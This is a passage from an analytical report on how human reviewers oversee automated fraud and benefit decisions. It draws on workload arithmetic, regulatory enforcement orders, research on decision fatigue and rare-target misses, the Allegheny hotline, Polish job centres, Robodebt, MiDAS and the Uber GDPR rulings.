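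Making a first judgement on every alert, at 14 seconds each, would increase the analysts' work by 37%. Without extra hours, the team would finish about 730 alerts in the time it now takes to review 1,000. If analysts made first judgements on only a 10% sample of alerts, the team would finish about 965.

The benefit of judging first depends on how many flags are wrong. Suppose the system flags 1,000 orders of $200 each, 5% of the flags are wrong, and judging first reduces acceptance of wrong flags by 15 points, as in the puzzles. The team would reject seven or eight fewer honest buyers and save about $1,200, at the merchant's estimate of $160 per false rejection. Each correction would take about half an hour of analysts' time. But a missed fraud costs $600, so if judging first also led analysts to approve two more of the 950 real frauds, the savings would disappear. If 27% of the flags were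 wrong, the team would save about $6,500, and 11 extra missed frauds would cancel that.

That makes it hard to justify having reviewers judge every alert before they see the machine's verdict at a retailer with accurate flags. The case is stronger in a benefit agency, where a wrong flag does more harm and an extra minute adds little to a long review.

In the 5% example, requiring a first judgement on a random 10% of flags would prevent only about one false rejection per 1,000 flags, so the sample is mainly useful for auditing how analysts decide without the score. A team could prevent more false rejections in the same hours by choosing where to require a first judgement. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues divided the participants who worked under time pressure by how much bad advice they accepted. On hard puzzles, answering first raised the average score of the more reliant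 half from 55% to 70%. The other half scored about the same either way and finished sooner when they saw the advice first. Participants' tendency to accept bad advice was fairly stable over the session, so a manager could in principle identify the analysts who would benefit from judging first, provided the team had enough cases with known answers to measure that tendency.

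## Alert volumes, backlogs and long shifts

In most fraud departments, workload limits review time more than any countdown on the screen. If a team reviews every alert on the day it arrives, the average time available is

seconds per alert = analysts × productive seconds per analyst ÷ alerts

Ten analysts with seven productive hours each can spend 84 seconds on each of 3,000 alerts, or 42 seconds on each of 6,000. Forty-two seconds is not unreasonably short for a retail order, since the merchant's analysts spent about 38 seconds of their own time on each one when they could see the score. It would be far too short for a laundering alert that covers months of payments.

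The table shows what happens when alerts increase but the team stays the same size. The third column applies the worked example from the theory section, so its values are illustrative.

| Alerts per day | Seconds each, if the team reviews them all | Wrong flags cleared at that speed | Alerts left over each day at 84 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 84 | 40% | 0 |
| 3,300 | 76 | 37% | 300 |
| 4,500 | 56 | 29% | 1,500 |
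| 6,000 | 42 | 22% | 3,000 |

A small daily overload can create a large backlog. If 300 alerts are left over each day, the backlog reaches 75,000 after 250 working days. If volume then drops to 2,850 a day, the team reviews only 150 more alerts than arrive each day and needs another 500 working days to clear the backlog.

Delays start before a team reaches full capacity, because alerts arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, with one analyst and random arrivals, the average time from an alert's arrival to its decision is the average review time divided by the share of the analyst's time that is free. That is five times the average review time if the analyst is busy 80% of the time, and 20 times if the analyst is busy 95% of the time. Delays are shorter when ten analysts share a queue, but they still rise steeply near full capacity.

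A manager who cannot add staff or overtime has four options: shorten reviews, let the queue grow, raise the score at which a case becomes an alert, or close alerts in bulk without anyone reading them individually.

### What regulators found at overloaded firms

US regulators' orders against financial firms include examples of all four, mostly involving money-laundering alerts. Regulators issued these orders because the firms had failed, so the orders do not show how often busy teams fail. They concern missed and late reports, so they contain little about honest customers whom hurried analysts wrongly reported.

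In its *Consent Order* (2025), New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) found that the alert backlog at Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, rose from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. Block had failed to predict how Cash App's growth would affect alert volumes and staffing, and its new monitoring tools also generated more alerts. Its procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report, the notice that US financial firms send to the authorities. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days to start an investigation and 129 days to file a report. NYDFS fined the company $40 million. The order gives no staffing numbers or error rates, so it is evidence of delay but doesn't show whether analysts reviewed alerts less carefully.

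Transaction activity at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was 25 times higher in November 2021 than in January 2020, Payments Dive reported. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, and it hired over 1,000 contractors to "burn through" them. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra of the 2023 New York order, an audit firm checked about 73,000 alerts that three of the contractors had cleared, and more than half failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled, and another failed on 73% of a sample of one kind of alert.

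These are the only error rates for human reviewers in any of the cases, and they do not isolate the effect of speed. According to White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, the contractors had too little training and Coinbase had no adequate way to audit their work, so they might have failed even without time pressure. If the three contractors were individuals and not firms, they cleared about 24,000 alerts each and were probably rushed, but we still can't tell how many of their errors came from haste and how many from inexperience.

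TD Bank's managers considered shortening reviews while the bank had a backlog of alerts. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), traces the problem to 2016, when the head of the investigations unit reported being short more than a dozen full-time employees but recommended waiting before hiring. By 2018, the bank had over 70,000 backlogged alerts and was meeting its own time benchmarks on fewer than 60% of alerts. In 2019, a senior executive called the situation "really concerning." The global head of anti-money-laundering work replied, in part, by proposing to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor" and reduce analysts' time. FinCEN did not report how much time the bank cut or whether accuracy fell.

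TD also hired contractors, whose work some employees called "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent," and still left thousands of alerts uninvestigated for almost a year. The bank cleared the backlog in 2020 after adding full-time staff, offering overtime and improving its processes. By 2022 it employed fewer people on this work than in 2020, although alerts had kept rising. A source in American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* describes a similar cycle at other banks, which hire contractors after a regulator's order and let staff go once the backlog is gone, leaving them unprepared for the next rise in alerts.

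As investigators at TD worked through the alerts in early 2019, requests to close customers' accounts rose by 62.5% and filled another queue. Until about that summer, one person reviewed all the requests to close retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion. A retailer that hurries its analysts could have the same problem if they escalate more orders than its senior analysts can handle.

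TD paid $3.1 billion to settle with four US authorities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). TD never monitored most of its transactions, so the sum doesn't measure the harm from rushed reviews. The bank admitted the facts in its criminal plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

### Keeping alerts out of the queue

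A firm can also protect review time by generating fewer alerts. TD had planned to include payments through Zelle, a transfer service run by US banks, in some of its existing checks for terrorist financing. It dropped the plan in August 2020 because an analysis showed that this would create too many alerts. TD did not start a check designed for Zelle until February 2023.

Bank of America provides the clearest example of a threshold that held down the number of cases. Its system gave each alert points, grouped the alerts by customer, and opened a case for an investigator only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) reports that the bank originally set this threshold by judgement and kept it until December 2023. In its own tests, the bank found that 38% to 45% of the groups just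 below the threshold warranted a suspicious activity report. A recalibration in 2021 nevertheless reduced the points overall, with "case load reduction" as a stated purpose.

When the bank finally lowered the threshold, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and to need about 750 more staff. A review of past activity then found nearly 8,900 missed reports, covering almost $4 billion. In October 2026, three federal authorities announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion.

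The system never gave investigators those 8,900 cases, so they did not miss them by hurrying. But there were also too few investigators for the cases it did open. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that Bank of America filed no report on 18% to 44% of potentially suspicious activity. The OCC attributed this to both the shortage of investigators and the system's failure to open cases, but the range does not show how much each contributed.

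Raising a threshold can be a reasonable response to overload. Suppose the team with 6,000 alerts keeps its 84-second reviews by dropping the 3,000 lowest-scoring alerts. If 1% of those are fraudulent, it misses 30 frauds, and longer reviews of the rest may well catch more than that. If 40% are fraudulent, it misses 1,200. A manager can find out which situation she is in by having analysts review a random sample from just below the threshold. Bank of America had such results and kept the threshold anyway. (Its 38% to 45% is the share that warranted a report, which requires only suspicion, so the share that was actually laundering could be much lower.)

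Closing alerts in bulk carries the same risk. In April 2026, the OCC issued an order against a savings association in the north-eastern United States whose automated triage closed a very high percentage of its alerts. National Law Review's *The OCC's Recent Consent Order Is a Warning for Community Banks* explains that the system's logic, data and methodology were deficient, and that it closed alerts that should have been reviewed further. The OCC also found weak compliance staffing, but that does not show that the bank adopted automatic closing to save staff time.

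These orders show that firms under pressure use all four options. None of the orders includes data on how accuracy changes with review time, so they cannot show how many more mistakes an analyst makes when her time per alert falls from 84 seconds to 42.

### Patent examiners who lost time on promotion

Research on patents provides the cleaner test. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that each promotion at the US patent office raises an examiner's expected output, which leaves her less time for each application. Examiners average about 19 hours per application, and those in the highest grade studied get roughly half as long as those in the lowest.

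Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their promotions, so their results don't depend on some examiners being naturally stricter than others. After promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality, so the examiners were not just getting better at recognising good applications.

A promotion changes an examiner's time allowance, but the examiner is also more senior and more experienced, and may feel freer to approve an application. Frakes and Wasserman allowed for experience, but they could not vary the time allowance without also changing the examiner's rank. Their study is still stronger evidence than the enforcement cases because it compares the same people with more and less time, in their normal jobs, over many thousands of decisions.

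It applies best to laundering investigations and benefit claims, which can take hours. Rushed reviewers probably err toward the decision that takes less work. A patent examiner has to find grounds to reject an application, so one who runs out of time is more likely to approve it. A laundering analyst has to write up the suspicion to report a customer, so a rushed analyst may close the alert instead. In online retail, the merchant's analysts seemed to check more before approving an order than before rejecting one, so haste could lead to more rejections.

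### Credit officers and the dispute over decision fatigue

Overtime lets analysts review more alerts without spending less time on each, but they may make worse decisions after many hours of work. According to the theory of decision fatigue, making one decision after another tires people until they favour whichever option takes the least effort.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examines 26,501 decisions by credit officers at a major bank on whether to give easier repayment terms to customers struggling with their loans. The officers approved fewer requests around midday than early or late in the working day. Baer and Schnall regard refusal as the default option, and estimate that the bank would have collected about $509,000 more in one month if its officers had approved requests at the early-morning rate all day.

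This study is unusually close to fraud review because the officers were bank employees making repeated decisions about financial risk. But approvals recovered in the afternoon, so it does not show a steady decline over a long shift. The recovery could be explained by a lunch break, or by a difference in the requests if officers left awkward ones until late morning. The bank did not randomly assign requests to times of day, so any unrecorded difference between them would look like fatigue.

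Andersson and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses' judgements on a national medical advice phone line and registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. They found no credible evidence that the nurses' judgements changed as the theory predicts, and their statistical tests favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

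Differences between the jobs may explain the conflict. A telephone nurse listens to a patient describe symptoms and has a set of questions to ask, so it is hard to skip the evidence. A credit officer works through files alone and can stop reading early. Callers also reach whichever nurse is available, while office workers can often choose which file to open next. If the midday dip at the bank came from the order in which officers took their files, it was not a fatigue effect and the findings do not conflict.

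The two studies may also be too narrow to detect some effects of fatigue, because each tested only for a shift towards one type of decision. A tired analyst might instead make more wrong approvals and more wrong rejections, which her approval rate would not reveal.

The healthcare study deserves more weight as evidence on the general theory, because it used tests chosen in advance and a large set of decisions. But it does not show that a fraud analyst is as accurate in the tenth hour of a shift as in the first, because lack of sleep and night work can impair people regardless of how many decisions they have made.

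No published study appears to link fraud analysts' shift length to their error rates. Banks and retailers could do such a study with records they already keep if they assigned alerts to analysts at random and later established which decisions were wrong. Limiting shift length is a reasonable precaution, but no direct evidence supports it yet.

### Missing what rarely appears

High volumes of alerts often consist mostly of false ones. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) write in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* that laundering alerts rarely lead to a case worth pursuing. An analyst working through such a queue may correctly close hundreds of alerts before reaching one that matters.

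In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses for rarer targets the prevalence effect.

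If the same rates held in a queue of 3,000 money-laundering alerts, 30 of them genuine, analysts would miss about nine of the genuine cases. At the 7% miss rate from the balanced condition, they would miss about two.

Part of this effect is sensible, because an ambiguous shape is more likely to be harmless when targets are rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that rarity changed people's decision threshold, not their sensitivity. This shift is harmful when a miss costs much more than a false alarm, as it does for the merchant. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when people returned to rare targets without feedback.

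Fraud analysts also make repeated decisions with little feedback, so a similar shift is plausible. But they read records instead of searching pictures, and unlike the people in these experiments, they have a fraud score that gives them some information about the odds in each case. They can also escalate a case when they are unsure.

The two experiments at the online merchant do not support the prevalence effect, which predicts that analysts catch a larger share of frauds when fraud is more common. Without the score, analysts caught a smaller share in 2021, when fraud was common, than in 2022, when it was rarer. This comparison is a weak test, though, because the analysts may not have realised that fraud was unusually common in 2021, and the 2022 figure includes frauds that they only escalated.

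Wrong flags become rarer as a model improves. If the prevalence effect applies to these flags, analysts will then catch a smaller share of the model's errors. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 flags are wrong and analysts override half of those, leaving 100 uncorrected. A better model produces only 50 wrong flags, but analysts have grown used to agreeing with it and override just 30% of them, leaving 35 uncorrected. Customers are better off with the new model, even though analysts now correct only 15 errors in the same hours they once spent correcting 100.

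## Override records and official inquiries

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted wrong advice. At a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed staff wrong scores while they were deciding real cases.

### A hotline where staff caught some wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports to this hotline. A call worker listens to each report and decides whether to send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county added a model that gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The model uses official records to predict whether a child will later be removed from home and whether someone will call about the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. The study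 left out reports that the law requires the county to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse.

The fault made some database queries return zero even when a family had a history with the authorities. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most scores were the same or close, but some reports had carried the mandatory label by mistake and others lacked it when they should have had it.

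| Reports | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Would have deserved the mandatory label, before the county had the tool | 58% |
| Deserved the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Carried the label | 66% |
| Carried the label by mistake | 57% |
| Showed a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Showed a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers declined to investigate 34% of the reports that carried the label, although each refusal needed approval. They declined 43% of the reports labeled by mistake (the catch rate) and probably about 29% of those labeled correctly (the false override rate). The 29% estimate is based on the finding that workers investigated reports that deserved the label at about the same rate whatever score they saw. The catch rate was therefore about 14 points higher than the false override rate. Workers could partly tell wrong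 labels from correct ones, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

The workers who screened reports did better when scores were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated those with understated scores about twice as often as the rest. The investigations supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were understated, and for 15% of the others. Even when the fault had lowered the removal score by more than 12 points, screening workers were as likely to investigate as if they had seen the mandatory label.

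Workers corrected less for scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated these reports much like others with the same score. This finding is less encouraging for fraud review, where an inflated score can harm an honest customer. The pattern may depend on the job, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh.

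The hotline workers could decide correctly without noticing that a score was wrong, because they had the call itself and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's history even when the model had received a zero. They had learned the job without a score, so they knew how to read those records. The tool displayed no reasons for its scores, and the researchers are unsure whether reasons would have helped. With a list of the model's inputs, workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have decided they did not need to open the original files.

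"Wrong" here means only that the score differed from the recalculated one. A report that showed 18 instead of 17 counts as wrong, whether or not the child was in danger. The recalculation also used later versions of the records, and the roles of the adults in a case can change as it develops. If an investigation led staff to update the file, the corrected score would partly reflect the decision to investigate. The researchers think such changes are unlikely to have mattered much.

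A shortage of investigators may explain some of the overrides. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it could not handle more. Workers therefore had a reason to decline to investigate a labelled report even if they believed the score. This could raise the override rate, but it does not explain why workers overrode wrong labels more often than correct ones.

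A retail fraud analyst has less new information to work with, because the model has already used most of the facts on the screen. A benefits officer who telephones a claimant is more like the hotline worker, because the claimant may mention something that no database contains.

### Job centres that rarely changed the category

Polish job centres also gave staff a machine's recommendation and the power to change it. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. People in profile II could apply for training and subsidised work, while almost nothing was available to those in profile III. According to figures published by HIIG, a German internet research institute, 33% of the unemployed were in profile III.

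*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that staff changed fewer than 4% of the profiles. At the hotline, workers overrode 34% of mandatory labels.

The override rate was low even though many job centres were dissatisfied with the program. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiles useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the program seldom overruled it, and concluded that government policy and the way offices were run both played a part.

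One cause was paperwork, since employees had to write a justification if they changed the program's profile but not if they accepted it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds excessive workloads, too little training and unclear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

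The recorded rate also misses some disagreement. The program scored the answers to 24 questions, and the employee entered 16 of those answers while interviewing the unemployed person. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that staff sometimes chose answers to steer the result. An employee who thought someone belonged in profile II could pick answers that led there and then accept the program's recommendation, and the log would show agreement. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many employees let the computer decide, while others treated the profile as one part of their own assessment or adjusted it to suit the person.

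Fraud systems that take typed input from the reviewer could have the same problem. If a benefits officer records whether a claimant's explanation was "credible" and the model then recalculates its score, she can overrule the model without recording an override.

The number of wrong profiles is unknown, so the Polish figures cannot show what share of errors staff caught. The law required job centres to match help to each person's needs, but the labour ministry set its secret formula to place fixed shares of people in each profile, at first 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. That is more than twice the share whose profiles staff changed by overriding the formula.

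Staff may also have seen little point in objecting. In 2011, before the program began, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people received any training, subsidised work or similar help. Moving someone to profile II let them apply for help but did not create a place on a course. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the unemployed could do little about a wrong profile themselves, because the system gave them no right of appeal.

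The government dropped the program in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against it. The court objected that a minister's regulation, rather than an act of parliament, had set out which personal data the program could use. It did not rule on whether the human check worked.

### Benefit agencies that acted on matched data

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS make findings of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so a person who had earned all the money before losing the job would seem to have hidden income while claiming benefits.

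The state later reviewed the findings. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, published the results in 2018.

| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Fraud findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone, but nearly 10,000 of them were still false. These figures do not show what share of the computer's mistakes staff caught, because they cover only findings of fraud. If an employee cleared an innocent claimant, there was no finding to review.

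Suppose staff received 100 flags, of which 85 were wrong, the same share as in the automated findings, and confirmed all 15 that were right. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must also have confirmed about 12 wrong flags and cleared the other 73, or 86% of the wrong flags. But staff may instead have received more accurate flags and done very little checking. Without a count of the claimants staff cleared, the error rates are consistent with both explanations. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single step in the process.

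Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar arithmetic to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and averaged it over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half, would average A$1,000 a fortnight. They would appear to have had undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, and the scheme would calculate a debt they did not owe.

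The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, described how officers came to do less checking. They had previously investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. From 2016, the department instead asked recipients to explain mismatches online. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves and might need payslips from years earlier. If they did not supply details, the department averaged their income. The number of cases it opened rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

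Staff were still formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. But the EDPS reports that inquiries found many processed the notices without proper review, because internal policies and performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. The EDPS considers that these employees understood the system well enough to overrule it and in theory had the power to do so. If that is right, better training would not have solved the problem, because employees who stopped to question a debt fell behind on their targets.

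In autumn 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records seemed to show that they had left the country and not come back. In an earlier trial, HMRC had compared such cases with payroll records, which can show that a parent still works in the UK, but it dropped that check when it expanded the scheme. Thousands of the families had never moved abroad. Some had returned by a route that the travel data did not cover, and others had not taken the flight they booked. HMRC apologised and brought back the payroll check.

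A reviewer who saw only the travel data would probably have agreed with the suspensions. Payroll records could have contradicted that data because they came from a separate source, as the hotline's telephone call did.

### Investigations written by language models

Banks are starting to give analysts a written case for each alert. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a money-mule detection system at the Singapore bank OCBC, where all ten researchers worked. The system's yield, which they define as the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as mules, rose from 61% to 89%. The three analysts read the language model's account of each case before they decided, so the yield reflects both the system's accuracy and the analysts' willingness to agree with it.

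The yield also leaves out mules who never reached an analyst. The system scored between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts had time to review about 100. The paper estimates that the model finds 82% of mules, but it bases this estimate on reviewed cases. Suppose the system scores 25,000 cases, and 89 of the 100 reviewed are mules. If one in 1,000 of the remaining cases is also a mule, the bank has missed 25 mules and found 78% of the total. If one in 100 is, it has missed 249 and found 26%, with the same yield of 89%. The bank could estimate the share it finds only by reviewing a random sample of the remaining cases.

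The written accounts contained errors. Evaluators who did not know which language model had written each account rated the chosen model's accounts 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. Common mistakes across the three models tested included exaggerating how much a fact had contributed to the score, sometimes tenfold, and wrong interpretations of the ratio of money received to money sent. All 20 cases were confirmed mules, so the evaluation did not cover accounts that make an honest customer look guilty, which could do the most harm.

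The language model's instructions are to identify "suspicious patterns or red flags" that explain the score, so its accounts are likely to be one-sided. An analyst who reads only the model's account sees the evidence for fraud and has to look for an innocent explanation herself.

One of the two published examples may contain a mistake of this kind. The written account treats it as suspicious that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The model's most influential input was the number of days since the customer's birth, so the 32 years could be the customer's age. The analyst confirmed the case as a mule, perhaps correctly and on other evidence. The paper does not measure how often analysts noticed errors in the written accounts or how often an error changed their decision. The bank could measure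 both by planting known mistakes in some of the written accounts.

The fraud analyst assistant built by Shuster and colleagues does the investigation itself. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan each step, query a database of transactions and write a report. Another language model then classifies the transaction as fraudulent or legitimate based on the report. In a test on 500 transactions, half of them fraudulent, the system caught over 98% of the frauds, and about 98% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent.

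Both sets of transactions were synthetic, and fraud is much rarer in a working queue than in either set. On one of the sets, the published figures imply that the tool wrongly classified about 2.4% of honest buyers as fraudulent. If it kept the same error rates in the online merchant's review pool, where 15% of orders are fraudulent, about 88% of the orders it classified as fraudulent would actually be so. It would probably do worse there, because the merchant's analysts get the orders that are hardest to judge.

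Most merchant names in one dataset contained the word "fraud", and the language model classified every transaction as fraudulent until the researchers removed the word. Human reviewers face a subtler form of this problem when they see a flag. A second language model rated all of the evidence as relevant and logically consistent. No fraud analysts took part in the evaluation, so it could not show whether an analyst would spot a mistake in a fluent seven-step report or save time by reading one.

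### How the hotline differed from the failures

The hotline differed from the Polish job centres and Robodebt in several ways at once.

| | Hotline | Polish job centres | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The call, and full family records | An interview, but a secret formula | Payroll records, which staff no longer routinely sought |
| Authority to override | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for mandatory labels | Yes on paper, but some managers prohibited it | Yes in theory |
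| Time | Enough to inspect the records, in the researchers' view | Excessive workloads | Pressure to issue many notices |
| Incentives | Too few investigators for every report | Written justification for each change | Targets for volume |

Reviewers probably needed independent information to disagree with the model, since a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has little basis for doing so. But such information was not enough, because Polish staff interviewed each person and still seldom changed a profile openly.

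Staff in all three places had formal authority to override, so that authority was not sufficient either. Hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation, which sounds more demanding than a written justification, yet they did so in a third of cases. Perhaps supervisors approved readily because each refusal meant one fewer investigation. Managers in Poland, by contrast, thought overrides could get them into trouble.

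An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, which EDPS describes, provides better evidence on incentives. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from a biased AI system and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the biased ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A fraud analyst whose employer cares mainly about losses might similarly accept flags on honest customers despite doubting them.

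Time is the hardest of the four to judge. None of these inquiries or studies reports how long staff spent on a case, so they cannot show whether longer reviews would have led to more corrections. Heavy workloads in Poland and volume targets in Australia are consistent with the results of experiments on hurried reviewers, but staff there also had other reasons to agree with the machine.

Sztandar-Sztanderska argues in *How Context Matters* (2025) that research on oversight has concentrated on individual reviewers' mental limits and neglected their surroundings. She uses the Polish case to identify four groups of influences, relating to policy, the organisation, staff professionalism and the technology. This is a useful correction to the laboratory studies, whose participants had no manager or backlog. However, these influences also make the cases harder to interpret, because a badly run office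 tends to have problems in several of these areas at once.

Because the cases differed in information, authority, time and incentives all at once, they cannot show the separate effect of each. The automated systems also differed in accuracy. The hotline's scores were usually close to correct, while most of the automated findings in Michigan were false. How the cases became public also affects the comparison, since Robodebt and MiDAS became known because they failed, and the hotline's fault became known because the county chose to disclose it. An agency could learn more by changing one condition at a time. For example, it could stop requiring written justification for overrides at a randomly chosen half of its offices, while leaving workloads and targets unchanged.

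## What courts and regulators accept as human review

In Europe, organisations have more legal duties when a machine alone makes a serious decision about someone than when a person makes it with a machine's help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision, or EU or national law authorises it. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a possible purpose of such a law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found similar restrictions in 20 of the 41 policy documents it reviewed.

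Closing a bank account, dismissing a worker or stopping a benefit usually affects a person enough for Article 22 to apply, while rejecting an order for headphones probably doesn't. An organisation that wants to act on a fraud flag in the more serious cases can avoid the prohibition by having a person decide. Under European regulators' guidelines, that person's part must be more than symbolic, and they need the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a Dutch case note.

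### Uber's review team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to fraud review on 4 April 2023. Uber had permanently deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and had given three of them no details of the allegations.

Uber denied that software had made the decisions. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's defence that a program first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the company's operational risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's internal protocols, they had to examine both the software's information and other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. Another law firm, De Clercq, reports that both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The lower court accepted Uber's description of this process as proof of meaningful human involvement.

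The appeal court did not accept it for three of the four drivers. According to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from the group that brought the case, the judges found insufficient evidence that the staff's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not provided:

- an explanation of how the employees had influenced the decisions
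- information about the employees' qualifications and knowledge
- evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side
- examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to make it permanent, a gap that WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

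Uber lost because it described a review procedure but could not show what its Kraków staff had done in these cases. The ruling does not establish that they agreed with the software blindly. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber continued to insist its process included "meaningful human review". The accounts of the judgment mention no demand for review times or an override rate, but a record of how many fraud signals the team had dismissed would have been better evidence of its influence than the protocols.

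An interview shows that a person took part and that the driver had a chance to object, but the employee conducting it may have already made up her mind. A careful analyst who spends 20 minutes on a file without calling anyone may leave much less proof of review. Anti-money-laundering teams can't warn a customer about a report, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as case notes that cite facts outside the score and past alerts that analysts closed.

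The Dutch court's finding also determined who could demand an explanation, because the judges held that the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš criticises this reading as too narrow, since an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally decides, and he prefers the Austrian regulator's broader interpretation. Under the Dutch court's reading, a customer wrongly rejected by a real reviewer has a weaker claim to an explanation than one whose case nobody reviewed.

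In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other automated decisions about drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts after a fraud flag and permanently removed drivers with persistently low ratings. The authority found that no person had assessed these cases. Uber has appealed, and its spokesperson said company policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

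This finding matters to any fraud team that freezes an account first and reviews it later. The drivers lost their income as soon as they were flagged, even when the deactivation was temporary, and the authority's deputy chair said a human should have looked at the decisions first. A thorough review the next day might not be enough.

### When the score counts as the decision

In the Uber case, one company ran the software and employed the reviewers. Banks and retailers often buy scores from a supplier, which can then argue that it only provides information and its client decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a version of that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will meet their payment commitments.

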